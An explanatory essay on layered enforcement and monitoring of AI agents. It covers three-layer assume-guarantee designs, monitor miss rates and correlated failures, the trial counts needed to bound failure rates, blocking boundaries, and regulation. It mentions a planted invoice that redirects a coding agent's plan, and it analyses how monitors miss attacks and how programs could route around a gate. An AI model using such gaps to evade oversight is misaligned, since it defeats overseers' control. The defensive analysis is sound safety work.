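In their May 2026 position paper, *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, Bensalem, Dong and colleagues argue that no single layer of enforcement can make an agent safe. They base this on when information becomes available. In their example, a caregiver asks a robot to visit three rooms, bring water if a resident needs it, and not disturb anyone's rest.

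| Layer | When it checks | In the care home | A possible counterpart for the coding agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| User | Before the agent observes the world | Does the plan follow the request and respect rest periods? | Does the plan stay within the repair of the billing job? |
| Operational | Once sensors show the current situation | Is one of the rooms closed for a medical procedure? | Is another migration already running? |
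| Functional | While the agent acts | Is the arm pressing too hard? | Is the disk filling up? |

A check of the plan can't reveal that a room is closed, and neither check can reveal how hard the arm will press. Bensalem and colleagues also require approval of the plan before any action, since some actions can't be undone. They therefore conclude that an architecture needs at least three stages.

The conclusion is partly a matter of definition, because Bensalem and colleagues would count a single program that ran all three checks at the right times as three layers with hidden boundaries. Their practical reason for separating the layers is that auditors can then test each one. The argument also assumes that the plan exists before the agent looks at anything, but a coding agent revises its plan after every tool result. If the planted invoice changes the plan, an approval given before the agent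 opened the invoice doesn't cover the change, so the user layer has to check each new plan.

The layers are connected by contracts. Each layer assumes something about its input and guarantees something about its output with a certain probability, and each guarantee supplies the assumption of the next layer. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) had already combined such contracts with Simplex for conventional control systems. With U, O and F for the three layers meeting their guarantees, the probability that a run is safe is

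P(safe) = P(U) · P(O given U) · P(F given O and U)

Bensalem and colleagues illustrate this with 0.95, 0.94 and 0.96, whose product is 0.857, so about one run in seven would still be unsafe. If only the separate success rates are known, the safe lower bound is their sum minus 2. With the paper's rates of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.92, that is 0.77. These inputs are estimates loosely based on other systems.

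They present another bound as a minimum, but it is a maximum because its formula leaves out the case in which all three layers fail. The formula adds the probabilities that two layers fail together and gives 0.83, while their exact calculation from the same figures gives 0.826.

After a model upgrade, Bensalem and colleagues would keep the contracts but estimate all the probabilities again from new runs. A layer's success rate is an average over the plans the current model produces, so it changes with the model. Wan and colleagues' bound covers the worst model, so it still holds after an upgrade, but it is much harder to achieve.

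### Testing the layers together

A company may also use two monitors to look for the same problem. Suppose each misses 10% of attacks. If their misses are independent, both miss 0.1 · 0.1 = 1% of attacks. If they miss exactly the same attacks, the combined miss rate stays at 10%. Neither monitor's own test results show where in this range the pair lies.

The two monitors could plausibly miss the same attacks if they use the same language model or read the same log. To find out, the company has to test both on the same attacks. If each monitor misses 100 of 1,000 attacks and 60 of those are missed by both, the pair misses 6%, six times the 1% that multiplying their miss rates would suggest.

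In Bensalem and colleagues' design, coinciding failures raise safety rather than lower it. A run is safe only if every layer succeeds, so fewer runs are spoiled when the layers fail on the same ones. With their figures, safety is 0.787 if failures are independent and 0.826 if some are shared. A company therefore needs to know whether a second layer repeats the first layer's check or does a different job before it can tell whether correlated errors help or hurt.

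Testing for rare failures takes many trials. If failures occur at rate p, the chance of seeing none in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives

n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3, so p ≈ 3/n for small p

A test of n trials without a failure therefore shows with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

| Claim about the failure rate | Trials needed without a single failure |
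| --- | --- |
| Below 10% | 30 |
| Below 1% | 300 |
| Below 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |

Showing that two monitors both miss less than about 1% of attacks, without assuming that their misses are independent, takes about 300 attacks on the pair, with none that both miss. A company might instead test each monitor separately on 30 attacks. If neither monitor misses any, each has a miss rate below about 10%, but multiplying the two rates to claim 1% assumes independence.

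The rule assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. Three hundred rewordings of one planted invoice are closer to one trial than to 300. A new model may attack in new ways, so the trials have to be repeated from zero after an upgrade. The parts of the argument that hold for any model still apply.

### Monitors without the power to block

In *The Two Boundaries*, McCann (2026), who works for the company Mashin, objects that a monitor that can't block an action doesn't govern the agent at all. The paper compares what a system can do with what its controls cover. If a monitor covers 99% of the ways an agent can act, and each action independently has a 1% chance of being uncovered, the chance of at least one uncovered action is 63% after 100 actions and 99.996% after 1,000.

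McCann's alternative is to separate computing from acting. Programs can only produce requests, such as "send this message to this address", and a single boundary checks each request before carrying it out. He argues for this using Rice's theorem (1953), which implies that no algorithm can decide for every program whether its behaviour will comply with a given policy. Checking whether a request has the required permission is much simpler.

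The point about blocking is right for irreversible harm, and a monitor without an actuator can't support a claim that something never happens. But the 63% is the chance of an unchecked action, not a harmful one, and real agents use the same few tools repeatedly, so their actions aren't independent. Rice's theorem also doesn't prevent a monitor from checking each action as it occurs, as McCann's own boundary does.

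The alternative is also hard to implement. A coding agent has to run ordinary programs, which open files and connections themselves, so approving "run the tests" means approving whatever code the agent has just written. The company would have to confine those programs so that all their effects pass through the boundary too. McCann acknowledges that most existing agent frameworks would need a new architecture, and that a boundary enforces whatever policy it is given, even a bad one.

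A monitor that only detects can still limit the damage. Hugging Face cut off its attackers' network access and replaced stolen credentials because it had detected the intrusion. OpenAI used the failures of its long-running model to create new tests and improve its monitor. Detection also lets a company find out when a rule at the boundary is wrong. McCann accepts that layers of imperfect checks can make many systems safe enough, and argues only that they shouldn't be the sole protection where a single failure would be severe.

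### What institutions ask for

The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's lifetime and check that the system still complies with the law. Providers must report serious incidents to the authorities, generally within 15 days of learning of them. Organisations that use such a system must also monitor it and keep its automatic logs for at least six months.

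An amendment that entered into force in July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as assessing people's creditworthiness, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. An agent that checks loan applications would probably fall under the earlier date. An agent that repairs a billing job probably isn't high-risk, even though it can read every customer's invoices.

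In its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework of 2023, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asks organisations to monitor how AI systems behave in use and to plan how to override them, respond to incidents, recover, and take a system out of service.

In September 2026, OpenAI called for safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use and setting. Industries such as nuclear power and railways have long used them. The duty to monitor and report can be met without a verified fallback, but a safety case for the coding agent would have to explain what happens when the monitor raises an alarm and why that is enough.

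The argument would also have to list its assumptions, such as the disk's maximum write speed and the absence of any path around the gate. Monitoring after release can show when one of these assumptions stops being true. The argument fails as soon as a developer gives the agent a new tool that opens its own network connections, even if the model, the gate and the fallback are unchanged.
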